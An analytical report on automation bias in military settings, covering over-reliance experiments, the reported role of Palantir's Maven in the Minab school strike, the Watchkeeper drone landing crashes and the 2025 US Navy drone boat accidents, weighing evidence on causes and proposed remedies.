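Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to a robot that gives random advice. In a simulated drone mission, 135 university participants in a laboratory and 423 people online completed 12 trials. In each trial, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, gave its opinion. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them in half of the trials, regardless of who was right, and they never learned whether their answers were correct.

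When the robot disagreed, the laboratory group reversed 58.3% of their identifications and the online group reversed 67.3%. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1% before the robot gave its opinion to 53.8% after it disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. A humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box (67.9% of answers reversed, compared with 65.1%), so a less lifelike interface would not have helped much.

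These people relied on the robot far more than its performance justified, but their behaviour was consistent with what they believed. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. It would have been hard for people to tell that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have. If two judges disagree half the time, at least one of them must be guessing, but the disagreements don't show which one. Participants were unsure of their own answers, so they had reason to suspect themselves.

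Holbrook's percentages look much higher than Horowitz and Kahn's partly because they cover only the trials in which the adviser disagreed. The table makes the results comparable. Where a study reports only an overall rate, the last column gives the highest possible figure, assuming the adviser disagreed in half the rounds and nobody changed an answer it had agreed with.

| Experiment | People | Answers changed, all rounds with advice | Answers changed when the adviser disagreed |
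|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | 23% | At most 46% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 135 university participants | About 30% | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 423 adults | About 35% | 67% |

### Army cadets

Very few experiments have involved military personnel. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

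The cadets changed 14% of their answers and the civilians 23%. To isolate automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Both figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right, which were about half the total. In the study's regression, which covers only rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and beliefs about AI.

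Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which would make under-reliance much more common than automation bias. These figures are doubtful. The cadet analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). About 258 of the 516 would have had correct advice, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets turned it down 89% of the time. More likely, many of them had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

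### Missed failures and refused advice

In all these experiments, the adviser offered an opinion. Automation bias also includes failing to act when a machine gives no warning, and research on ships comes closer to that problem. Jevon Chan wrote a doctoral thesis at Newcastle University on the skills of ships' watchkeeping officers, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (2024). In an interview with Digital Ship, *A system is only as good as the operator using it*, Chan said that 70% of participants had failed to react to a simple autopilot failure. This suggests that trained people can also miss faults, but it is weaker evidence than the target experiments. The figure's meaning depends on how long the fault lasted, whether an alarm sounded, and how many of the same people would have noticed a similar fault while steering by hand.

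Some people reject a machine's advice, especially on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers for ethical decisions in the military, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and nobody advised by the robot described following it blindly. But this evidence comes from what people wrote about their decisions, and someone who sincerely distrusts computers may still defer to one when unsure what a picture shows.

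### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Experiments with students and online volunteers can show that a particular feature, such as a label describing the adviser as fully tested, changes how people behave, but not how often a trained crew would make the same mistake. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model how armed forces identify targets. A real targeting team can ask for another image or a colleague's opinion, and its members know something about how their equipment fails. The cadets' results also suggest that rates measured in the general public may be too high for soldiers.

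The experiments may also understate the danger. Their advisers were right about half the time, whereas a system in service may be right almost every time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, which is too short to develop the trust that comes from months of good results. Testing the effect of that trust would require studying serving operators over a long period, on familiar equipment with occasional planted errors.

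### The Maven system and the Minab school strike

An American missile strike on a school in Iran is the most serious recent case in which officials have blamed over-reliance on AI. US planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and draws up strike plans. It uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for striking them.

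Maven saves a great deal of labour. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that 20 people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

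On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, while Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that it was walled off by 2017 and had a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. The school also had its own website, and none of these facts depend on leaks from the Pentagon.

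The explanation of how the school became a target depends on leaks. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told reporters that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. When the administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, planners had less time to check targets, and Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into several minutes. The officials also said some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

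Other outlets, including Hindustan Times in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, repeated this account and credited it to Bloomberg. Their reports therefore do not independently confirm it.

Former military officials gave a different account in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the base had probably been on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the signs of a school or failed to record them. On this view, more use of AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite images and a simple internet search would have found the school. Both accounts could be true, since people could have put a bad entry in the database and others could later have trusted software to catch it.

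A Palantir spokesperson told reporters that the company is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI independently chose to attack the school.

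The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry, which began in March. By September, officials were saying the report had been almost complete for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department planned to withhold it until after November's midterm elections. ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, an Iranian news agency's summary of O'Connor's article, said the results were still unannounced about nine months into the war.

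### What would show that over-reliance was a cause

The database entry was wrong before Maven processed it, and staff working on paper would have started with the same error. Over-reliance could therefore have contributed only if someone would have caught the error without Maven. Missing it because of Maven would be an error of omission, which the aircraft and drone experiments did not measure. Nobody at Central Command is known to have identified the building as a school and then changed their mind because of a computer's output.

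Maven's records could help to establish whether staff deferred to the software. They might show who opened the Minab file, for how long, whether they looked at a recent image, and whether the screen displayed the date of the intelligence. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on the file with an hour to spare may well have been trusting the software, but if the same reviewer had 300 files to clear in that hour, time pressure would be enough to explain the short review. Messages and training material from before the strike would be better evidence of what staff expected from Maven than interviews afterwards, when staff may find it convenient to blame the software.

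Investigators could also compare how often reviewers caught outdated entries before and after Maven arrived, adjusting for the time they had. A better test would be an experiment in which trained reviewers, some with Maven's recommendations and some without, check a list containing known outdated entries, with the same time per target. If the group with Maven missed more, that would be good evidence that the software made people less careful. It would not prove what happened at Minab, but together with the records it could make a strong case.

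### Do the proposed remedies work?

Training is the most popular remedy, and the cadets' results offer it some support. They followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, and West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. But the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. They took the test in 2025 rather than 2022, and they got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but it finds no significant effect of background in AI, and one would expect an effect if teaching about AI explained the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short course could make novices more trusting without teaching them when to doubt. Practice at spotting a particular system's mistakes may be more useful than general lessons about AI, but these experiments did not compare the two.

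Another proposal is to display how confident the system is or how well it has been tested. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, describing an AI adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than 2 percentage points. Cadets responded more strongly, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had this label. The label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment shows only that cadets paid attention to it. Such a label could make them more accurate if it were honest, but could do real harm if it were misleading. A high confidence score might also have been useless at Minab, where the date of the last check would have been more informative, because software can give a high score to a record that is ten years out of date.

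Holbrook and colleagues suggest forcing a delay, so that people have time to think before they see or act on advice, and showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals, but they did not test either measure on decisions about targets. Their own participants had to commit to an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still gave way when it disagreed. Committing first is clearly not enough when people are unsure of themselves, though it may still reduce deference. The study could not measure this because it had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

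The harm done by a delay depends on the target. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can spare very little time, but a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years can usually wait. Ten minutes of extra checking for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. For fixed sites, most of that work could be done before a war starts.

A second reviewer helps only if they are likely to catch what the first one missed. If two reviewers each overlook 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if both consult the same outdated record, nearly all of the 20% may get through. The Minab target passed through a process that traditionally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, so adding another person at the end might have achieved little. Cadets were about as likely to change their answers for a human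 analyst as for an AI, which suggests that the second reviewer should examine the evidence before learning what the first one decided.

The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm came closer to an independent check, because their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. Their reviews were optional but had become routine. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. The officials who described the inquiry could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

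Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that it had already caught some anomalies. Judging its usefulness would also require knowing how many it had missed and how many of its warnings were false. Staff may also check less carefully themselves, because they now have more reason to expect Maven to catch outdated intelligence. If reviewers used to catch half of the outdated entries and now catch none, the software would have to catch more than half to improve on the old result.

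## The Watchkeeper drone losses and their official inquiries

Watchkeeper was a British Army surveillance drone, 6.5 metres long, that took off, flew and landed automatically. Its crew sat in a ground station and chose where it went and when it landed, but they could not directly control the engine or tail. An onboard computer controlled them by following hand-written rules, without any machine learning.

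Thales UK won the Watchkeeper contract in 2005, and the Army planned to have a first working capability by 2010. The programme was delayed, partly because software certification was stricter than expected. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, confirmed the design's airworthiness in 2013, and Army flying began in 2014. By June 2018 five aircraft had crashed. Two of them dived into the runway because the computer had recorded them as on the ground while they were still airborne. In both cases the crew had switched off automatic checks that would have aborted the landing, so over-reliance on the machine does not fully explain these two crashes.

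### How the computer decided that the aircraft had landed

A Watchkeeper prototype had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear that detected contact with the ground. Thales removed it because such switches had sometimes failed on Watchkeeper's predecessor, the Hermes 450, and because the Army wanted to use rough landing strips that could damage the switches. A switch remained on the nose wheel, but it only kept the laser and radar from operating on the ground. The flight computer did not use it to decide whether the aircraft had landed.

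The computer worked that out from other sensors, using rules set out in the Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the inquiry into the second landing accident. An approach begins at a waypoint called the connect point, where two laser altimeters switch on. The aircraft descends at 3 degrees and eases to 1.5 degrees at 7 metres above the runway. Once the altimeters read less than 1 metre, the computer starts looking for a touch. It registers one when, for a tenth of a second,

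*a* − *q* > 7,

where *a* is a measure of the change in vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, and *q* is the pitch rate in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. In a normal landing the main wheels hit first, which raises *a*, and the nose then comes down, which makes *q* negative. Both push the total up. But the rule does not need a jolt. If the nose drops at 12 degrees per second, the total passes 7 even when *a* is −4.

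After the aircraft touches the runway, the computer checks for a bounce, waits for any bounce to end, and records that the aircraft is on the ground. It then moves the tail to push the nose down, so that the nose wheel grips the runway and can steer. If the aircraft is in the air, the same command starts a dive.

Several automatic checks could abort a landing and send the aircraft round for another attempt. One was triggered if the altimeters showed the ground too close, too early in the approach, and another if the aircraft was not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the altimeters first reading under a metre. The crew could switch off many of these checks individually, or all of them at once with a command called Master Override, after which only the crew's own abort button could stop a landing. Thales recommended using Master Override when another attempt might put people at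 greater risk.

### October 2014: a wet runway and a gust

On 16 October 2014 a civilian crew was landing Watchkeeper WK031 at West Wales Airport near Aberporth, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that the crew wanted to land it before a storm arrived. They also worried that the wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and make the computer abort the landing. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that they selected an override for disagreements in altimeter height, and then Master Override.

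Master Override also affected when the computer began checking for touchdown. If it was on and the altimeters were faulty, the computer began checking at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in the GPS height. At 55 knots on the planned descent, that is about 17 seconds earlier. WK031's altimeters misread, and while the computer was checking for touchdown, a gust produced the required combination of acceleration and pitch. The computer registered the aircraft as on the ground and pushed its nose down while it was still in the air.

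In February 2015, before its final report was ready, the inquiry panel gave the Ministry of Defence's project team formal safety advice about the software. The team decided that the fault threatened the drone's usefulness and not anyone's safety, because a crash would probably happen on the runway. It also thought the same weather was unlikely to recur. Thales proposed modifying the altimeters, changing or removing touch detection under Master Override, or fitting a physical wheel sensor. None of these changes was made in time, because the team was waiting for the final report and Thales was waiting for the team. The Army resumed flying in March 2015, and the ministry did not publish the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) until August of the following year. By then a second Watchkeeper had crashed in much the same way.

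### November 2015: fog at Boscombe Down

The flight on 2 November 2015 was a training sortie from Boscombe Down, in southern England, for two soldiers who had just qualified on Watchkeeper. When their aircraft, WK006, returned that afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The procedure for landing in low cloud, printed on the crew's reference cards, required them to switch off the check for flying too close to the ground, because cloud could trigger it falsely. They switched it off before the first approach and never switched it back on.

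At 15:38 WK006 reached the connect point. Its laser altimeters picked up reflections from the cloud just beneath it and read 0.53 and 0.85 metres when the aircraft was over 300 feet up. The computer began checking for ground contact, detected none, and aborted the landing after 2.8 seconds. The crew saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" and commanded a landing again, expecting the aircraft to resume its approach. It turned towards the start of the landing route instead, so they aborted manually.

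On the second approach the altimeters misread again. This time the computer also registered a touch and a bounce, and the crew's display briefly showed "Air Jump", the computer's term for a bounce. The 2.8 seconds ran out, and WK006 climbed away safely with the same timeout message on the screen.

After talking to the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew selected Master Override to make sure the aircraft would land. On the third approach, the aircraft reached the connect point at 362 feet, slightly above the planned glide path, and pitched down sharply to meet the path. That manoeuvre satisfied the rule for a touch. The time limit expired again, but Master Override now blocked the abort. Three and a half seconds after the connect point, when the aircraft was at 325 feet, the computer recorded it as on the ground.

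WK006 flew on normally for another 57 seconds. At 136 feet the computer found that the altimeters disagreed with its other height data and stopped using the altimeters. It did not correct the "on ground" record that the false readings had made possible. At 23 feet it began to ease the descent, moved straight on to its post-landing steps, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees, about 100 metres short of the touchdown point. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

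The crew had other options, since the inquiry's figures for fuel load and consumption imply that WK006 could have stayed up for more than seven hours. The captain felt pressure from the crew's duty hours, although they had about three left. The captain also felt pressure from the approach of darkness, which was a better reason to hurry because neither the crew nor the ground team was used to night landings. The crew also thought air traffic control was becoming agitated with them, but investigators heard no agitation in the recordings.

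### Why software that followed its specification surprised the crew

The panel compared the flight data with the software's specification and found that the conditions for each step had been met. The specification was wrong because it defined "on the ground" as a sequence of sensor readings that an aircraft could also produce while flying through cloud.

Some of this was foreseeable, because the altimeters' manufacturer gave their effective range as 1 to 50 metres and WK006 switched them on at about 110 metres. An accurate reading was unlikely at that height, so a reading under a metre should have been suspect. The panel thought it reasonable to test the altimeters at that height, but not to use their readings to start looking for the runway, at least in a drone meant for all weathers. The computer had barometric and GPS heights that would have shown the error, but it did not compare them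 with the altimeter readings until later in the approach.

The crew had mode confusion. They believed the aircraft was still approaching the runway, but the computer had already recorded a touchdown. The message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" did not reveal that the computer had been trying to detect the runway from above 300 feet. "Air Jump", which indicated a bounce, would have helped only someone who knew that a bounce requires an earlier touchdown. A crew that understood the landing logic would have seen two aborts in fog as a reason not to use the override, but without that knowledge the aborts look like a nuisance that the override would fix.

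The inquiry listed three causes: the use of altimeter height at the connect point, the cloud, and the flawed software logic. It classed Master Override as one of 11 contributory factors, meaning things that made the accident more likely. That seems too weak, because on the second approach the aircraft had the same cloud, bad readings and false touch, and it climbed away. The override was as necessary to the crash as the cloud. The crew do not necessarily deserve most of the blame, since they had been given a single command that removed every automatic check and little explanation of what those checks detected.

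### Training, manuals and supervision

The Defence Safety Authority (2016) inquiry found that crews had been given little explanation. Instead of an aircrew manual, they had an electronic technical publication, which contained too little about landing, and reference cards that were not always consistent with it. The overrides for altitude deviation and ground proximity were swapped, which was a known problem. The panel asked for manuals and training material to give the exact wording of every warning a crew might see.

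Supervision was also weak. The authorising officer, a civilian contractor, had 435 hours on Watchkeeper but no specific training for that role. He did not put on a headset during the recovery, so he could not fully discuss the problem with the crew. The flying supervisor had not qualified on Watchkeeper and learned of the difficulties only when the aircraft crashed. Neither the brigade that flew it nor the command above it had any officers qualified on the type. The panel noted that crews of other British military drones, such as Reaper, routinely consult their chain of command or the manufacturer before acting. WK006's crew did neither, although they had enough fuel to wait for an answer.

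Better training would probably have helped, but it could have covered only the known conditions for a false touch. The panel had the flight data, help from the manufacturers and supervised access to the software specification, which belonged to the Israeli company Elbit, but it still could not say whether other conditions might produce one.

### What certification had and had not checked

The flight computer's software had a safety integrity level of 3, on a scale where 4 is the most demanding. Nothing in the inquiry suggests that the software departed from its specification. Certification appears to have been good evidence that the software would follow its specification, but much weaker evidence that doing so would land the aircraft safely in fog.

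The clearest gap was in the operating limits. The technical publication described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, which the authority's director general said was untrue. The Release to Service, the document that permits military flying and sets its limits, contained no restriction on cloud or visibility during landing. Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own flights at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the Army's crews or the official responsible for the type's airworthiness. The soldiers checked the rules that morning and complied with them, so the panel accepted that launching was reasonable, but it still listed the decision to fly in such a forecast as a contributory factor.

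The response to the 2014 crash was also narrow. The project team asked whether the same weather would return, but the aircraft's own nose-down manoeuvre caused the second false touch. It would have been more useful to ask how many ways the aircraft could satisfy the touch rule in the air. From the end of January to May 2015, when the team was deciding what to do about the safety advice, it had no active independent safety adviser, and no rule required it to respond formally. The director general accepted that the risk to life was probably low, but said that the duty holder, the person answerable for that risk, should decide whether to call it a safety problem or a capability problem, not the project team.

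Even the low estimate of risk depended on people staying clear of the runway. The safety case relied on observers to ensure this, but the panel doubted that they could. After WK006 crashed in the fog, the ground team could not tell the fire service exactly where it was.

### Three more losses

Two Watchkeepers crashed into Cardigan Bay, off west Wales, in early 2017. Cambrian News' *Military inquiry after drone crashed into sea* and Janes trace the February loss to moisture or ice in a pitot sensor, which measures airspeed from air pressure. For the March loss, the Defence Safety Authority (2019) told investigators to look for similarities with the landing accidents. They found a computer failure instead, and Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* adds that inadequate training contributed. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree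 In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* describes the fifth loss, in 2018, which the Aviation Safety Network's user-written *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* places in the initial climb. That would fit an aircraft going around after a bad landing.

| Aircraft and date | Place | Trigger | What the automation did | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WK042, 3 February 2017 | Cardigan Bay | Moisture or ice in an airspeed sensor | Flight controls malfunctioned and the aircraft stalled | Thales was testing an ice-detection system |
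| WK043, 24 March 2017 | Cardigan Bay | Flight-control computer failure about 20 minutes into the flight | A back-up component did not work | Royal Artillery pilots training under Thales instructors |
| WK050, 13 June 2018 | Near Aberporth | Landing beyond the planned touchdown point | Apparently climbed away before hitting a tree near a school | 47th Regiment Royal Artillery |

Watchkeeper carried two pitot probes and two flight computers in one unit, so that one could fail without the loss of the aircraft. Both 2017 accidents happened despite this redundancy. Janes reports that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". The panel investigating WK006 had earlier come to a similar conclusion about British knowledge of the landing system.

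### The programme's record and its defence

None of the five Watchkeeper crashes is known to have hurt anyone, which is the strongest point in the aircraft's favour. The ministry told The Register (*Two drones, two crashes in two months*, 2017) that the 2017 losses had caused no injury or death, and that it had paused flying only briefly. It later said it had dealt with the issues behind WK050's loss. The director general thought the landing system worked as designed in good weather, and he was confident engineers could fix the software. He was less hopeful about the organisation around it, which he said lacked "air or aviation mindedness at every turn".

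This is still a poor safety record. Forces News puts the fleet at 54, so roughly one aircraft in eleven was lost in under four years. Even on the generous assumption that all 54 flew 500 hours a year from the start of Army flying until June 2018, five losses would amount to about one every 23,000 hours. WK006 had flown only 82 hours before its last flight, so the true rate was probably much worse. Nobody was injured, partly because of luck and partly because of where the aircraft came down. Three of the losses were at sea or beside a school, which does not support the idea that a failing Watchkeeper would stay on the runway.

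In November 2024 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, told Parliament that the government would retire the drone.

### Which lessons apply to learned software

Learned components can also meet their specification without being safe. Training rewards whatever the developers chose to measure, which can differ from a safe landing, just as Watchkeeper's touch rule did. Developers can also repeat the mistake the project team made after 2014, by adding the failed case to the training data and assuming that the problem has gone. Any system with an override needs to show its operators what the switched-off check has been detecting, whether people wrote the software or training produced it.

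Hand-written rules are easier to investigate and repair than a neural network. The panel could trace WK006's crash through a short list of conditions, including the threshold of 7 and the limit of 2.8 seconds, and identify which were wrong. It could also recommend a review of every circumstance in which the computer might register ground contact while still in the air, which is laborious but feasible in principle for hand-written rules. Engineers could require the GPS height to agree before the computer checks for ground contact, leave the rest of the landing code alone, and focus their retesting on what the change affects. Retraining a network could also alter its behaviour in other situations, so engineers could not limit the retesting in the same way.

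A network trained to recognise landings might have coped with the fog at Boscombe Down if its training flights had included cloud at the connect point. If it had been trained only on clear days, it might have made the same mistake or a stranger one. Only tests in real or simulated fog would show how it behaved.

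## The US Navy drone boat accidents of 2025

Unlike Watchkeeper, which had a single main contractor, the drone boats that the US Navy tested in California in 2025 combined products from several companies. One company built the hull and engine, and others supplied the steering software. Two accidents happened within weeks of each other, and both may have involved faults in how the companies' products worked together.

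Both accidents involved the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a speedboat about 5 metres long made by BlackSea Technologies of Maryland. It carries no crew and can run by remote control or steer itself. The tests were part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme that began in 2023 and aimed to buy thousands of cheap air and sea drones by August 2025. Ukraine had already used explosive speedboats to cripple Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but those are mostly remote-controlled. The Americans wanted boats that move in swarms without human command, which is harder, according to *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Dawn.

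### Three minutes in Channel Islands Harbor

*Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a book about the Pentagon's adoption of AI, gives the fullest account of the first accident. On 23 June 2025 support boats were towing several GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor, north of Los Angeles. The Navy wanted to try autonomy software from two defence companies, L3Harris and Anduril. As a precaution, the drones' engines were in neutral, and nobody was supposed to enable the software until the boats were well out to sea.

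A GARC running L3Harris's software suddenly lurched forward. Its autonomy mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects, had come on. The drone sped off with the towline still attached, surging and slowing, and swung back and forth across the towboat's bow. The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned and sped back towards the overturned boat. The captain of another towboat drove between them, and a third boat picked up the man in the water three minutes after the GARC first lurched forward.

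Keeping 80 metres away from everything is a sensible rule in open water, but a drone boat cannot follow it on a towline shorter than 80 metres, and the line would probably be that short in a marina. The drone can get no farther from the towboat than the length of the line, so nothing in the rule would stop the software from driving the boat away. A boat straining at the end of a line tends to swing in an arc, which fits the movements Manson describes. A hard sideways pull can roll a small towboat over, which tug crews call girting.

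The rule does not explain why the drone turned back, and Manson calls the reason unclear. Docks and hulls may have been within 80 metres on every side, so that the software rated every direction equally bad, but this is a guess.

### What the Navy confirmed

In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) said the accident happened at about 3.28 pm. A preliminary investigation indicated that the drone received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The captain declined medical attention. NAVWAR halted the activity for a safety review and added new procedures. It would not confirm that the drone was a GARC, and did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

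According to Manson, the safety investigation later found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a remote message that disabled the drone's safety lock, which was meant to keep it from switching into autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. The Navy says emergency responders rescued the captain and Manson says another towboat did, but both report that a command was sent by mistake.

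However, removing a lock does not by itself start anything. Either the boat also received a command to go autonomous, or its software was already set to take over and only the lock prevented it. The second case would resemble the Patriot shootdown of April 2003, when only the launchers' standby setting was keeping the missiles from firing.

Engineers then fitted the drone boats with a physical button to block accidental commands, and made the boats display their mode prominently. The button is probably the more useful change, because a stray radio message cannot trigger it. The display lets a towing crew check the mode before they set off. But the captain in June had no way to take control of the drone, and a display would only have shown him what was about to happen. He needed a wireless stop switch or a quick way to release the towline, and Manson mentions neither.

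### The July collision and the L3Harris contract

In July the Navy held another test off California, this time to showcase the Pentagon's leading drone boats. One of them, built by the Texas company Saronic, stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a GARC hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) visually identified the stalled boat as Saronic's Corsair model. It describes the GARC hitting a wave just before the impact and apparently continuing on its course afterwards.

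The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and it is still unclear whether the GARC was steering itself, whose software it carried, and whether it had data on the stalled boat's position. If it was steering itself under the same 80-metre rule as the drone in June, the rule failed. At 30 knots a boat covers 80 metres in about five seconds, which leaves little time to spot a low grey hull among waves. If somebody was driving it by remote control, the collision is much weaker evidence about the safety of autonomy.

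The only explanation that covers both accidents comes from an anonymous person with direct knowledge of them, who told Reuters that each involved both software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software. This is compatible with Manson's account of the June accident. The operator's mistake could do harm only because the software accepted the message and acted on it while the boat was under tow.

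Two anonymous sources also told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. The unit declined to comment and the Pentagon did not respond. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said that it stood behind the safety of its product. The report in Dawn gives no reason for the pause and does not state that L3Harris's software was on either boat in the July collision, so the pause does not establish that the unit found fault with the software.

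The Navy fired Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the office that buys drone boats, in May after its inspector general substantiated a complaint against him. His firing is therefore not evidence about either accident, although news coverage linked them.

### How one company's software drives another company's boat

The Navy has designed a standard enclosure for the GARC's communications and computing equipment and has tried both government and industry autonomy software on the boats, according to the US Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025). This arrangement lets the Navy change software suppliers without buying new boats. The public description does not explain how the parts exchange messages.

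An operator sends the boat a task, such as patrolling a stretch of water. The autonomy software combines the task with data from radar, cameras and satellite navigation to work out a heading and a speed. It sends these several times a second to the boat's own controller, which converts them into throttle and rudder movements. The controller sends back the boat's position, the state of the engine and the current mode. The boat also needs a way to select which commands to follow, because the autonomy software, a person with a remote control and an emergency stop may all be sending them at the same time.

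| What goes wrong between the products | What the boat may do | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| An operator unlocks the wrong boat, or unlocks one by mistake | Start steering itself when it should be inert | Require a physical action on the boat as well |
| The software has no way of knowing that the boat is under tow | Treat the towboat as an obstacle | Block autonomy until somebody confirms that the line is off |
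| The controller and the autonomy software disagree about who is in charge | Obey two masters, or neither | Let one component decide and announce the result to the others |
| The link fails and the last command stays in force | Hold its speed and heading | Discard any command after a second or two without a new one |
| The two programs use the same word differently | Cut the engine on "stop" when the sender meant "hold position" | Test each pairing on the water |

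The first two rows fit Manson's account of what happened in June. The others are common hazards when several suppliers build one system, and nobody has publicly linked them to these accidents.

Faults like these can get past testing because each company can test its own product and find nothing wrong. The controller carries out every valid command and the autonomy software sends only valid commands, but the boat still accelerates with a towline attached. Someone therefore has to test each boat with each program it might run. Three types of boat and four autonomy programs make 12 combinations, of which three need retesting after an update to one program and four after an update to one boat's controller.

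The Pentagon wants to mix products even more freely than this, but it had not yet found reliable software for commanding drones from several makers at once, according to a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report summarised by DroneXL (2025). Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchasing of robotic systems, told senators that the intended solution is an open design with standard interfaces (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Standard interfaces should prevent many format errors, such as one program sending knots to another that expects metres per second. They help less when both programs read a message correctly but neither was designed for the boat's situation.

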